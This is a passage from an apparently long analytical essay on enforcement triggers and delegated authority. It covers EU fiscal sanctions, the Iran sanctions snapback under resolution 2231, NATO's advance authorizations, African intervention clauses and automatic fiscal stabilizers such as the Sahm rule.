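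A WTO case begins when a government that is losing money files a complaint, and that government has every reason to continue through all four steps. A fiscal case instead depends on the Commission, which also has to work with the country on everything else. Dermine and Larch argue that the system lacks a "neutral advocate", because the same institution assesses the figures and makes the political judgement. They would separate the two jobs, for example by giving part of the assessment to the European Fiscal Board, an independent advisory body. They would also give the EU's court a larger role. The treaty already provides for legal action against an institution that fails to act, which might have given the word "shall" some force in the Belgian case.

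### Can a fine deter if nobody ever pays it?

The Council formally found that Belgium, Spain and Portugal, the three governments that reached this stage, had not complied, yet none of them paid a fine. The absence of fines would not by itself prove that the system failed, because a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out, but the findings of non-compliance show that this threat did not work perfectly. By Schelling's formula, if running a larger deficit is worth half as much to a government as the fine would cost it, the chance of a fine must be above one in three to deter it.

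Italy is better evidence for deterrence. In 2018 its government openly rejected the EU's fiscal rules. It became more cooperative while the Commission was discussing sanctions, and the Commission took no further action. Sacher concludes that cooperative behaviour and even small reform efforts are enough to avoid punishment, but that the Commission might still fine a government that defied the rules openly and persistently. The threat may therefore discourage open defiance while doing little to reduce deficits. One case is weak evidence, particularly as investors were also demanding higher interest on Italian debt at the time.

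Dermine and Larch point out that many countries have followed sound policies since the fiscal rules came into force in 1997, while others have broken the limits clearly and repeatedly and built up very high debts. The countries that complied may have done so for their own reasons. Much of the period also predates the reversed vote, so the record cannot show the vote's separate effect.

By 2020 the European Fiscal Board was recommending that the EU replace financial sanctions with incentives, but the EU kept the sanctions and made them smaller. Its April 2024 reform provides for fines of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until the government takes effective action, so it would take two years of maximum fines to reach the old 0.2%. When the Commission proposed the change in 2023, it argued that lower fines could be used more often. A smaller fine should be easier to recommend for a country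 in difficulty. But the officials who spared Spain and Portugal had objected to punishing cooperative governments at all, and one of Sacher's interviewees already regarded the old amount as symbolic. Under the reform, the Commission still decides whether to recommend a fine.

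## What happens automatically when a state breaks a nuclear agreement?

Very little happens automatically under most nuclear agreements. Inspectors report a suspected breach, and two groups of governments then decide whether it was a breach and what to do about it. A 2015 agreement with Iran, however, included *snapback*, the automatic return of suspended sanctions unless the UN Security Council votes to keep them suspended. France, Germany and Britain used it in 2025. Russia and China could not stop them, but a year later both still denied that the sanctions had returned.

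### Two early attempts

The League of Nations tried automatic punishment first. Under Article 16 of its Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises was automatically considered to have committed an act of war against all the others, which had to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. In October 1921, before anyone had used the article, the League's Assembly adopted resolutions letting each member decide whether a breach had occurred and allowing sanctions to be applied gradually. When Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, most members agreed within days that it had broken the Covenant. Their sanctions began on 18 November, excluded oil, and ended the following July, after Italy had conquered the country.

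The second attempt came in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activity. Violators would face swift and certain penalties, and no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape them. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto in a Council where it expected to be outvoted. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed in the Security Council, where removing the veto required the consent of every country that had one.

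### From the inspector to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, mostly under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out what happens after a breach. Much of the process is formally compulsory, but someone has discretion at every step.

| Who acts | What the Statute requires | What they can still decide |
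| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors | Report any non-compliance to the Director General | Whether a discrepancy is a mistake or a breach |
| Director General | Pass the report to the Board | How to word it, and when to stop asking the state for explanations |
| Board of Governors (35 states) | Call on the state to correct any non-compliance it finds, and report it to the Security Council | Whether there was any non-compliance, and when to report it |
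| Board, if the state does not correct the breach | Nothing | Whether to cut off technical help or ask for equipment back |
| Security Council | Nothing | Whether to respond at all |

The IAEA Board decides by simple majority whether a state is in non-compliance, and no member has a veto. But the IAEA Statute doesn't define non-compliance or set a deadline for reporting it, so the Board can delay a finding or avoid using the term. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. That same year it found Libya in non-compliance over a secret weapons programme that Libya had voluntarily given up, and reported this to the Security Council for information only.

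The Security Council has fifteen members. A decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

In the three most important cases, the delay came at different stages:

| Case | From the Director General's report or demand to the Board's finding | From the finding to the report to the Security Council | From that report to the first UN sanctions |
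| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea, 1993 | 51 days | Same day | 13½ years |
| Iran, 2003 to 2006 | 841 days | 133 days | 322 days |
| Iran, 2025 to 2026 | 12 days | 454 days | No new sanctions by October 2026 |

North Korea's inspection agreement came into force in April 1992, and within months inspectors had evidence that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. On 9 February 1993 the Director General demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and immediately reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. It first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb.

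With Iran, most of the delay was at the Board. On 6 June 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate a halt to Iran's uranium enrichment, and the Board made no finding until 24 September 2005, after Iran had resumed some of the work. The Board reported Iran on 4 February 2006, and sanctions followed on 23 December. The delay had some benefit, because Iran suspended enrichment for much of it. An automatic report in 2003 might have ended the talks.

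The Board made its next finding against Iran on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, but Russia and China can veto any new sanctions (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

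### A standing penalty for any state

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections department until 2005, proposed that the Security Council set the consequences in advance, in a legally binding resolution that named no country. Any state the IAEA's Board later found in non-compliance would have to give inspectors much wider access than usual. If it did not cooperate, it would have to suspend enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can produce material for a bomb. Leaving the NPT would not end inspections of its existing nuclear material. Since nobody would know which state came next, governments could agree on the rules without having to protect a friend or punish an enemy.

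The Council has never adopted such a resolution. One difficulty is that a standing penalty could lead the Board to make fewer findings, because each would have much greater consequences and the Board already delays findings when it dislikes what may follow. The European Commission did much the same with France in 2015.

A state that confesses, as Libya did, deserves different treatment from one that expels inspectors, and a fixed penalty might discourage confessions. Goldschmidt's design partly addresses this problem, because a cooperative state would face only extra inspections at first.

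Many governments also dislike the Security Council making law for all states. India and Pakistan complained of this in 2004, when the Council adopted resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The permanent members would lose the chance to bargain over each case, except in one version of the proposal, where the Council would still have to pass a short follow-up resolution against the state concerned. The general resolution would commit the Council to pass the follow-up, but a permanent member could still veto it.

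### How snapback turned the veto around

Snapback covered one country for ten years, which made it much easier to accept. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The agreement is called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The Security Council endorsed it unanimously in resolution 2231, according to the UN (2015). Four paragraphs of the resolution deal with a breach:

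- Paragraph 10 names the participants and encourages them to settle disputes through the JCPOA's own procedures.
- Paragraph 11 lets any participating state notify the Security Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member has proposed one after 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
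- Under paragraph 12, the old sanctions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day, unless the Council has adopted that resolution.
- Paragraph 13 urges everyone to resolve the issue in the meantime. It also notes Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own promises.

Suppose Britain wants sanctions on Iran and Russia does not. Normally, Britain needs nine votes for a sanctions resolution, and Russia can veto it. Under paragraph 11, Russia instead needs nine votes for a resolution to continue sanctions relief, and Britain can veto it. Sedehi calls this a "reverse veto" in *UN Sanctions on Iran*. Snapback gave a complaining permanent member the same power that negative consensus gives the winner of a WTO case.

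Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, an interview with Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, explains that negotiators chose the snapback design because they feared a veto if Iran cheated. Russia and China presumably found it easier to accept because they had already voted for the sanctions between 2006 and 2010. Snapback was set to expire on 18 October 2025, after which the Security Council would close the Iranian file.

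Galbraith's *Ending Security Council Resolutions* uses "trigger termination" for a clause that lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. David Caron proposed something similar in 1993, but resolution 2231 seems to have been the first to give individual states this power.

This trigger clause is odd because its indicator is one government's belief, and that same government is the certifier. The dam treaty had a gauge, a numerical threshold and an engineer to certify the reading. Here, "significant" has no definition. There is also no release condition, so lifting the sanctions again would take an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The only real limit is on who may give notice, and this caused the first dispute.

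### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA in May 2018. In August 2020, with the UN arms embargo on Iran about to expire, his administration notified the Security Council that Iran was in breach. In a letter to the Council (UN, 2020), American officials argued that resolution 2231 listed "the United States" among the participants and so gave it a fixed right to start snapback. They considered the JCPOA a non-binding political arrangement and argued that leaving it could not change the resolution.

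Nearly all the other members replied that a country that had left the agreement was no longer a participant. The Council's president declined to take the matter further. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back, but hardly any other government acted on this. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The American reading had some support in the text. It failed because a sanction only works if other governments apply it, and almost none of them accepted the notice, not even America's closest allies.

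### Thirty days in 2025

By 2025 the three European governments had been complaining about Iran for years. Iran began to exceed the JCPOA's limits in 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement, and it suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. Davenport argues in the Just Security interview that the Europeans were in a tough position because snapback would expire in October and the Security Council was unlikely to put new pressure on Iran after that. They offered to extend the deadline by six months if Iran resumed negotiations and addressed the most urgent concerns about transparency.

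They gave notice on 28 August. South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency, put forward the resolution to continue sanctions relief, and the Council voted on it on 19 September. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported it, Mishra reported in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. Nine members voted against and two abstained. On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending the JCPOA and resolution 2231 by six months and lost by the same margin, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025).

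The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September. The UN Secretariat gives the date as 27 September because it was still that evening in New York. Six resolutions came back into force, which require Iran to suspend enrichment and restrict arms deals and missile work. Davenport expected little economic effect because, since 2018, American sanctions had already ended most business with Iran.

Snapback worked as its designers intended. New sanctions would have needed nine votes, and even if all nine opponents of continued relief had voted for them, Russia and China would have vetoed them. The proposal to continue the relief failed without a Western veto because it received only four of the nine votes it needed. The procedure took 30 days, compared with three and a half years between the first report on Iran and the sanctions of 2006.

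The comparison makes snapback look a little better than it was, because the 30 days don't include the six years in which the Europeans watched Iran exceed the limits before they gave notice. They had one very large penalty, which they could use only once. A smaller automatic response to the first breaches might have been more credible, in line with Schelling's advice to threaten no more than necessary.

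### Was the notice valid?

Russia, China and Iran argue that snapback never happened. They say resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, permanently ending the old sanctions. Sedehi sets out their three arguments.

The first dispute is about good faith. Iran signed a cooperation agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September 2025. Its foreign minister accused the Europeans of ignoring that agreement and an understanding he said he had reached with his French counterpart.

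The second, and in my view of the texts the most substantial, concerns procedure.

Under the JCPOA's dispute procedure, a joint commission gets 15 days, foreign ministers get another 15, an advisory board gets 15 more, and the commission then has 5 days to consider the board's opinion. A participant may go to the Security Council only after that. In sequence, these steps take 50 days, and snapback adds 30, so the Europeans would have had to start by 30 July to finish before the expiry date. They opened a dispute in 2020, but the joint commission never met to consider it and the later steps never took place. Yet they had earlier told Iran that it could not reduce its commitments without exhausting the same procedure.

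The third argument is that a government that breaks an agreement cannot claim rights under it. The Europeans had promised to make sanctions relief usable, but they went along with American sanctions and added some of their own. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has generally been wary of such arguments. Iran's Foreign Ministry also cites the American failure of 2020 as a precedent.

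The Europeans rely on the wording of paragraph 11 of the resolution. Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador, told the Security Council that a participating state only has to give notice of an issue it believes to be significant non-performance. Unlike the United States in 2020, all three governments were still participants. Paragraph 10 also helps them, since it only "encourages" the use of the JCPOA's procedures. But the JCPOA is annexed to the resolution, and under paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, a complaining state is expected to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust those procedures. The European reading seems stronger, though clearer drafting would have left less room for dispute.

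Resolution 2231 does not appoint anyone, such as a WTO-style panel, to rule on whether a notice is valid, so each side could act on its own reading.

### Sanctions without anyone to run them

Most members of the Security Council consider the sanctions binding, and so does the UN Secretariat. Restoring the sanctions required no vote, but administering them requires consensus in the sanctions committee, which consists of all fifteen Council members. The committee's chair proposes a decision, which passes if no member objects within ten days. Sedehi points out that Russia and China can therefore block any addition to the sanctions list, any response to a violation, and the agenda.

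They have done so throughout 2026. The committee has had trouble getting a chair, and by August the dispute had also delayed the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees for a record eight months, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). In March the United States acted as chair because it held the Council's presidency, and it drafted a report, but Russia and China objected to it. In April they opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for a panel of experts that was supposed to monitor violations (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026).

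The panel never sat, and on 17 September Russia and China vetoed the resolution to extend its mandate, although eleven members voted in favour (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). They could not block discussion, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The Council met over their objections in March, June and July, each time after a vote of eleven to two.

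The drafters reversed the default for the main decision but left appointments to consensus, as with the WTO's appeal court. They could have let the UN Secretary-General appoint the experts and given the panel a mandate that lasted as long as the sanctions.

Western governments are looking for substitutes outside the Security Council. The United States wants a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). France has mentioned North Korea, where a group of governments set up its own monitoring team after a Russian veto ended the UN panel in 2024 (AP, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Such a team can publish evidence, but Russia and China need not cooperate with it.

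Some governments apply the sanctions. France's ambassador said in March that states from several regions had begun asking the committee for exemptions, according to a UN transcript. A state that thought the sanctions had expired would have no reason to ask. Without a panel to investigate, it is hard to know how many others quietly ignore them.

Iran has not complied. It has refused inspectors access to the bombed sites since June 2025, and after new American and Israeli strikes began in February 2026, inspections stopped everywhere except at the Bushehr power plant, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). The IAEA cannot say where Iran's enriched uranium is. It last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Two wars make it impossible to isolate the effect of the sanctions, and Iran had suspended cooperation two months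 before the Europeans gave notice. Iran's president said in September 2026 that the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Such an agreement would probably have to include lifting the UN sanctions again, which would require nine Security Council votes and no veto.

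## How far may NATO and other alliances act before their governments decide?

NATO's member governments have given the alliance's top general a few advance authorizations. He can get troops ready to deploy, and since August 2026 officers under him have been able to order jets to shoot down drones over the Baltic states. Sending an army into a crisis still takes a decision by the North Atlantic Council, where all 32 governments must agree.

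### Four decisions before anyone deploys

NATO says its standard crisis procedure has six phases. It begins with a warning from a member, a partner or the alliance's own intelligence system. The Council can drop the matter, ask for closer monitoring, consider diplomatic or precautionary steps, or order a full assessment. If it orders an assessment, committees study the crisis while the Supreme Allied Commander Europe works out possible responses. The Council picks one and tells the commander to plan it. He writes a concept and then a full plan, which goes to the members' military chiefs and back to the Council for approval. Even then, no troops deploy until the Council issues a separate order to execute the plan. The last two phases are the operation and the handover afterwards.

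The Council therefore decides at least four times between the warning and the deployment, and any member can object each time. The phases can overlap. The FOI memo also describes a "silence procedure" that avoids some meetings, but any member can still veto a decision, as under the EU's written procedure.

In the 2003 dispute over Türkiye, France, Germany and Belgium objected only to *planning* its defence. Belgium and Germany eventually agreed to move the request to a committee in which France did not sit. NATO dissolved that committee in 2010, after France had rejoined the military structure, so members can no longer get around a veto this way.

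### Troops on the runway

In June 2015 defence ministers gave NATO's supreme commander authority to "alert, stage and prepare" troops so that they would be ready once governments had decided, according to Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General (Stoltenberg, 2015, *NATO Speeds Up Military Decision-Making and Approves New Advance Planning*). Stars and Stripes reported that the commander had previously had to go through a cumbersome approval process even to stage troops.

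The new power mattered most for a spearhead force of 5,000 troops, which normally needed about five days to get ready. Stars and Stripes estimated that the power could save a couple of days in a sudden crisis, because the troops could travel to their aircraft while ambassadors were still talking. In terms of the dam example, part of the execution now happens during the negotiation, which takes as long as before.

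Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told the newspaper that the power would be meaningless without faster political decisions. That is too harsh if governments agree within a day or two, because the power would then remove most of the delay, but about right if they argue for a month. Eyal expected Russia to aim for a threat serious enough to frighten one member but too small to unite the rest. He wanted NATO to let the commander decide on rapid deployments inside its territory, or at least to let fewer than all the members approve them. According to the FOI memo, the second idea has made no progress because members would have to agree by consensus to give up consensus, and they would probably never approve a voting formula under which the United States could not be outvoted.

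### Plans that wait for a vote

The Council activated NATO's defence plans on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine (NATO 2022). Stoltenberg said the plans "give our military commanders some more authority within politically defined guidelines" (SpaceWar). The next day he announced that parts of the NATO Response Force were deploying for collective defence for the first time, and that the supreme commander would decide exactly where they went (NATO transcript). The alliance activated 8,500 land troops and raised the readiness of about 20,000 more (NATO Allied Command Transformation).

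The plans were thus contingency plans that needed a vote, and the vote activated an advance authorization. The vote took less than a day, but the conditions were favourable. Intelligence services had predicted the invasion well beforehand, nobody was attacking NATO territory, and the troops went to countries that wanted them.

In 2023 NATO leaders approved far more detailed plans for the north, centre and south of the alliance. ICDS's *Hague Summit Series* (2025) explains that these assign particular forces to particular roles in advance, so that units can rehearse in peacetime what they would do in war. The plans come with a pool of up to 300,000 troops at high readiness, compared with 40,000 before. A member in Türkiye's position would no longer have to ask the others to start planning. According to the 2024 FOI memo, the supreme commander was also expected to gain some power to move forces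 as a deterrent, while the Council would still decide whether to use them. The plans are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that power he has.

*NATO's revival of collective defence and the challenge of national commitments* (2024), by former NATO officials Williams and Lunn, argues that parliaments have barely examined these arrangements. During the Cold War, ministers set the level of ambition every two years and governments declared annually what forces they would provide. Now the supreme commander's headquarters deals directly with national defence chiefs. The plans reportedly run to 4,500 pages, and the military drew them up without costing them. Ministers who think a request is excessive will find it hard to challenge plans of that length.

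Williams and Lunn acknowledge that the commitments remain voluntary. National leaders approved the plans by consensus, and parliaments approve the funding and, in some countries, must also approve deployments. Governments can also take back forces they have assigned. In May 2026 the United States told allies that it would offer a third fewer fighter aircraft and no submarines for a crisis, according to Großwald's *Grynkewich Details US NATO Force Model Cuts*, which relies on reporting by *Der Spiegel*.

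The reply is convincing about the law but less so about practice, because the United States can refuse NATO's planners much more easily than Latvia can. It also implies that a plan counting on a government's brigade is worth less, because that government can withdraw the brigade.

### When there are only minutes

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter jets of their own, so allies have patrolled their airspace since 2004. The patrols were a peacetime mission to intercept and escort aircraft. They opened fire for the first time on 19 May 2026, when a Romanian jet shot down a drone over Estonia (LRT's *NATO fighter jet stationed in Lithuania shoots down drone in Estonia*, 2026). A French jet shot down another over Latvia on 8 June. Reuters correspondent Sytas reported that both were suspected stray Ukrainian drones.

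In July, NATO leaders meeting in Ankara turned the patrols into an air defence mission with the power to destroy "objects that pose a threat". The change took effect on 1 August, according to the Estonian Ministry of Defence. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* (2026) reports that the authority to fire moved from national capitals to the supreme commander's chain of command. It also reports that NATO command had made the decision on both drones that spring, so the summit may partly have formalized existing practice. The Council still discusses such incidents, but afterwards. It met on 12 August over airspace violations in Poland and Romania and expressed solidarity with the countries affected (NATO, 2026).

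Governments can still attach *national caveats*, which limit what NATO may do with their forces. In Afghanistan, some countries restricted where their troops could go and which weapons they could use, and some officers had to ask their government before joining a new operation. In air defence, one government may let its pilots fire based on a radar reading while another requires visual confirmation first. Tidey's *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?* describes a renewed effort in October 2025 to reduce caveats. NATO leaders had discussed reducing them in 2006, with little result.

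The evidence that caveats do harm is mixed. Mark Rutte, the current Secretary General, said caveats were "holding us back". Yet NATO officials said they had caused no problems the previous month, when nearly 20 drones entered Poland and allied jets shot some down. A caveat lets a member override the use of its own forces but not stop other members from acting. If the only jet close enough belongs to that member, however, the caveat has the same effect as a veto.

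Missile defence leaves even less time, since a ballistic missile can cross Europe in minutes. At their Lisbon summit in 2010, NATO leaders ordered officials to work out command arrangements for it in advance, under political control. The public knows that such arrangements exist, but the rules of engagement are classified, including what evidence an officer needs before firing and how far down the chain of command the authority goes. Even past use can be secret. Forces News' *NATO activates defence plans after Russian act of war in Ukraine* reports that Stoltenberg declined in 2022 to say whether governments had activated the defence plans before, in case the answer was not public knowledge. Secrecy keeps an enemy from operating just below the threshold for a response, but it also prevents voters from judging whether that threshold is sensible.

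### From preparing to shooting

| Step | Who can order it without a new Council decision | What governments still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare troops | The supreme commander, since 2015 | Which troops to provide |
| Send troops to a threatened member | Nobody, but once the Council activates a plan, the supreme commander chooses where they go | Whether to activate the plan |
| Shoot down an intruder over the Baltic states | Officers under the supreme commander, since August 2026 | Caveats on their own jets |
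| Fight a war | Nobody | Whether to fight, and with what |
| Use nuclear weapons | Nobody | Whether to use them at all |

Governments delegate less further down the table, mostly because mistakes do more harm and are harder to undo. If the commander alerts a brigade for nothing, little harm is done, so C in the earlier formula is small and he should act on weak evidence. Sending the brigade to Estonia costs more and might alarm Russia, and a war cannot be called off the next morning. In Tidey's article, Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations gives a political reason. Governments are more reluctant to give up decisions about their citizens killing or dying than any others.

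The third row is out of order. An officer may fire a missile over Latvia, but the supreme commander may not send a battalion there without a vote. The battalion can wait for governments to vote, but a drone would land before they finished. A mistaken shot also does fairly little harm if the target has no pilot. The patrols have shot down only drones, and Rutte said in 2025 that Russian planes that pose no threat should be "gently" guided out. The patrols have not yet faced the hard case under their new authority, a Russian pilot whose intentions are unclear.

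### Article 5 is not automatic

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges every member to help an ally that is attacked, but lets each government decide how. Under its terms, an armed attack on one member "shall be considered an attack against them all", and each must assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". It therefore doesn't automatically take every member to war, though people often describe it that way. According to the FOI memo, the United States insisted on this wording because Congress did not want to hand its power to declare war to an international body.

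NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, in September 2001, and doing so did not settle what the allies would do. They took until 4 October to agree on eight specific measures. Joining a consensus does not oblige a country to fight either. In 1999 Greece let the air campaign over Kosovo go ahead but stayed out of the combat.

NATO has also avoided defining the threshold. Stoltenberg said in February 2022 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, but that the alliance would not give an adversary "the privilege of defining exactly when". The vagueness serves the same purpose as the secrecy about rules of engagement, but it also lets members disagree over whether an attack has crossed the threshold, which is the opening Eyal worried about.

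NATO partly substitutes for an automatic clause by stationing soldiers in a likely attacker's path. After 2014 it placed multinational battalions in Poland and the Baltic states. Williams and Lunn call them a "tripwire" because they were too small to stop an invasion, but an attacker would have had to fight several countries at once. A government whose soldiers are already under fire is less free to decide that a statement of concern is all it deems necessary.

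### Eisenhower's secret authorization

On 22 May 1957 US President Dwight Eisenhower delegated the power at the bottom of the table, the use of nuclear weapons. He authorized certain senior commanders to use them without a further order if there was clearly no time for him, or whoever was acting in his place, to decide. Detailed instructions followed in 1959, covering defence against air attack on the United States, attacks on American forces abroad or at sea, and retaliation for a nuclear strike. Historians could piece this together only after the government began to declassify the documents in the late 1990s.

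Eisenhower gave this advance authorization because a surprise attack might kill the president or cut his communications. If nobody else could give the order, the enemy might escape retaliation. But Eisenhower wanted the world to keep believing that only the president held the authority. The secret part of the arrangement could not deter anyone. It could only allow retaliation if deterrence failed, and it carried a serious danger of false alarms. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a substantial Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if the telephone lines failed.

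The allies had a limited part in authorizing the use of nuclear weapons in advance. In December 1954 the North Atlantic Council let commanders plan on the assumption that they would use nuclear weapons from the start of a war, but stated that governments remained responsible for putting the plans into action. Canada agreed in 1957 to let American interceptors carry nuclear rockets over its territory in an air defence emergency. Britain obtained an understanding in 1958 that the American president and the British prime minister would decide jointly on nuclear attacks from American bases in Britain. The Council never delegated the decision to fire nuclear weapons. However, NATO's supreme commander in Europe also commanded American forces there, so Washington could give him authority that the Council had not.

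Under NATO's current published rule, a nuclear mission needs explicit approval from its Nuclear Planning Group and authorization from the American president and the British prime minister. France decides separately on its own weapons. According to the FOI memo, the United States could still launch a nuclear strike on its own if the allies could not reach consensus in time. An alliance council's refusal to consent therefore does not bind a member that owns the weapons.

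### Consent to intervention in Africa

African governments have used advance consent for a different purpose, to permit intervention against atrocities inside a member state. Foreign troops normally need an invitation from the country they enter or authorization from the UN Security Council, and a government that is massacring its own people will not invite them. Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union the right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Members gave up their right to object when they joined, although lawyers dispute whether the Security Council must still approve an intervention.

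Article 4(h) lets the African Union intervene without the target state's consent, but the Union's Assembly of heads of state must still approve the intervention by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and gave the government 96 hours to accept it. If the government refused, the Council threatened to ask the Assembly to use Article 4(h). Burundi refused, and the heads of state met in January 2016 and sent a delegation instead of the force.

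A 1999 protocol gives the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) a wider rule, which lets it intervene after the overthrow of an elected government. An overthrow is much easier to certify than genocide. When soldiers deposed President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger on 26 July 2023, ECOWAS leaders took four days to impose sanctions and give the junta a week to restore him or face measures that might include force. The deadline passed on 6 August, and on 10 August the leaders ordered their standby force activated. On 18 August an official said that they had set a date for the operation, but they never sent the troops.

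ECOWAS had its legal basis, indicator and deadline ready, but the members who would have had to fight had reasons to hesitate. Nigeria, by far the largest member, shares a long border with Niger, and its Senate urged the president to look for a political solution. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an intervention as war on themselves. The junta was also holding Bazoum, who might not have survived a rescue. By Schelling's rule, the threat was much larger than necessary, and the junta had good reason to doubt it. ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024, and Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left the organization in January 2025.

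The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has acted faster when someone with a claim to office asked for help. Its troops entered The Gambia in January 2017 on the day the election's winner took his oath in exile, and the defeated president left two days later. When soldiers tried to seize power in Benin in December 2025, Nigerian jets intervened the same day. Benin's government was still in place and had requested the intervention, so consent given in advance was not needed.

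## How well do automatic stabilizers and disaster payouts work?

Governments allow payments without a vote far more often than they allow the use of force without one. In a recession, tax bills shrink and spending on unemployment benefits grows under laws that parliaments passed years earlier. Economists call these effects *automatic stabilizers*. They work reliably, partly because nobody has to certify that a recession has begun. Schemes that pay only after somebody certifies a recession, an epidemic or a coming flood have a more uneven record.

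### A cushion without a trigger

Suppose a worker earns €3,000 a month and pays €900 of it in tax and social contributions. She loses her job and receives a benefit of €1,200. Her earnings have fallen by €3,000, but the money she can spend has fallen by only €900, from €2,100 to €1,200. The state has absorbed the other €2,100, or 70% of the loss. She can still pay for rent and food, which protects the incomes of her landlord and her grocer.

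*Automatic stabilizers and economic crisis* (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, 2012) estimated this share for the United States and 19 EU countries. It applied each country's pre-2008 tax and benefit rules to data on real households, so that governments' responses to the financial crisis would not affect the result. One simulation cut every household's gross income by 5%, and the other raised unemployment enough to cut total household income by the same percentage.

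| Simulated shock | Share absorbed in the EU | Share absorbed in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's income falls by 5% | 38% | 32% |
| Some people lose their jobs | 47% | 34% |

The gap is wider in the second row because European unemployment benefits are more generous. Benefits alone absorbed 19% of that shock in the EU and 7% in the United States. Countries ranged from 23% in Estonia to 82% in Denmark. When Dolls and colleagues applied each country's rules to the other countries' populations, the results hardly changed, so the differences come mainly from the rules.

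These figures somewhat overstate the stabilizers' effect, because the models assume that everyone entitled to a benefit claims it. The effect on spending is also smaller than the effect on income, since people with savings might have kept spending anyway. Counting only households that could not have kept spending without support, the stabilizers prevented at most 30% of the fall in demand in the EU and 20% in the United States.

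The newest estimate is similar. Bornukova and Riera Mallol (2026) simulated job losses in all 27 EU countries and found that taxes and benefits absorb about 44% of the lost income on average, from 17% in Bulgaria to 61% in Belgium. The average has not changed significantly since 2014.

Governments can still undo the effect of automatic stabilizers by passing new laws. In *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization*, Dolls, Fuest and colleagues included such changes and found that the share of lost income absorbed in the euro area fell from 48% in 2008 to 24% in 2011, as fiscal policy became much more restrictive. In some of the worst-hit countries the share was negative in some years, meaning that taxes and benefits made the loss of income worse.

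### The Sahm rule in 2024

Economists often confirm a recession too late for governments to respond in time. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American recessions, sometimes announces one after it has ended. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, wanted a faster signal that could trigger payments to households. Her rule is met when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous twelve months.

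American unemployment was 4.0% in May 2024, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. That was 0.53 percentage points above the preceding year's lowest three-month average of 3.6%, enough to trigger the Sahm rule, which has a threshold of 0.5 points. A month earlier, the difference was 0.43 points.

The rule had a very good record until then. It had fired by the fourth month of each of the nine recessions since 1960, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024). Twice, it fired slightly too early and then fired again after the recession had started. Its only outright false alarm was in November 1976.

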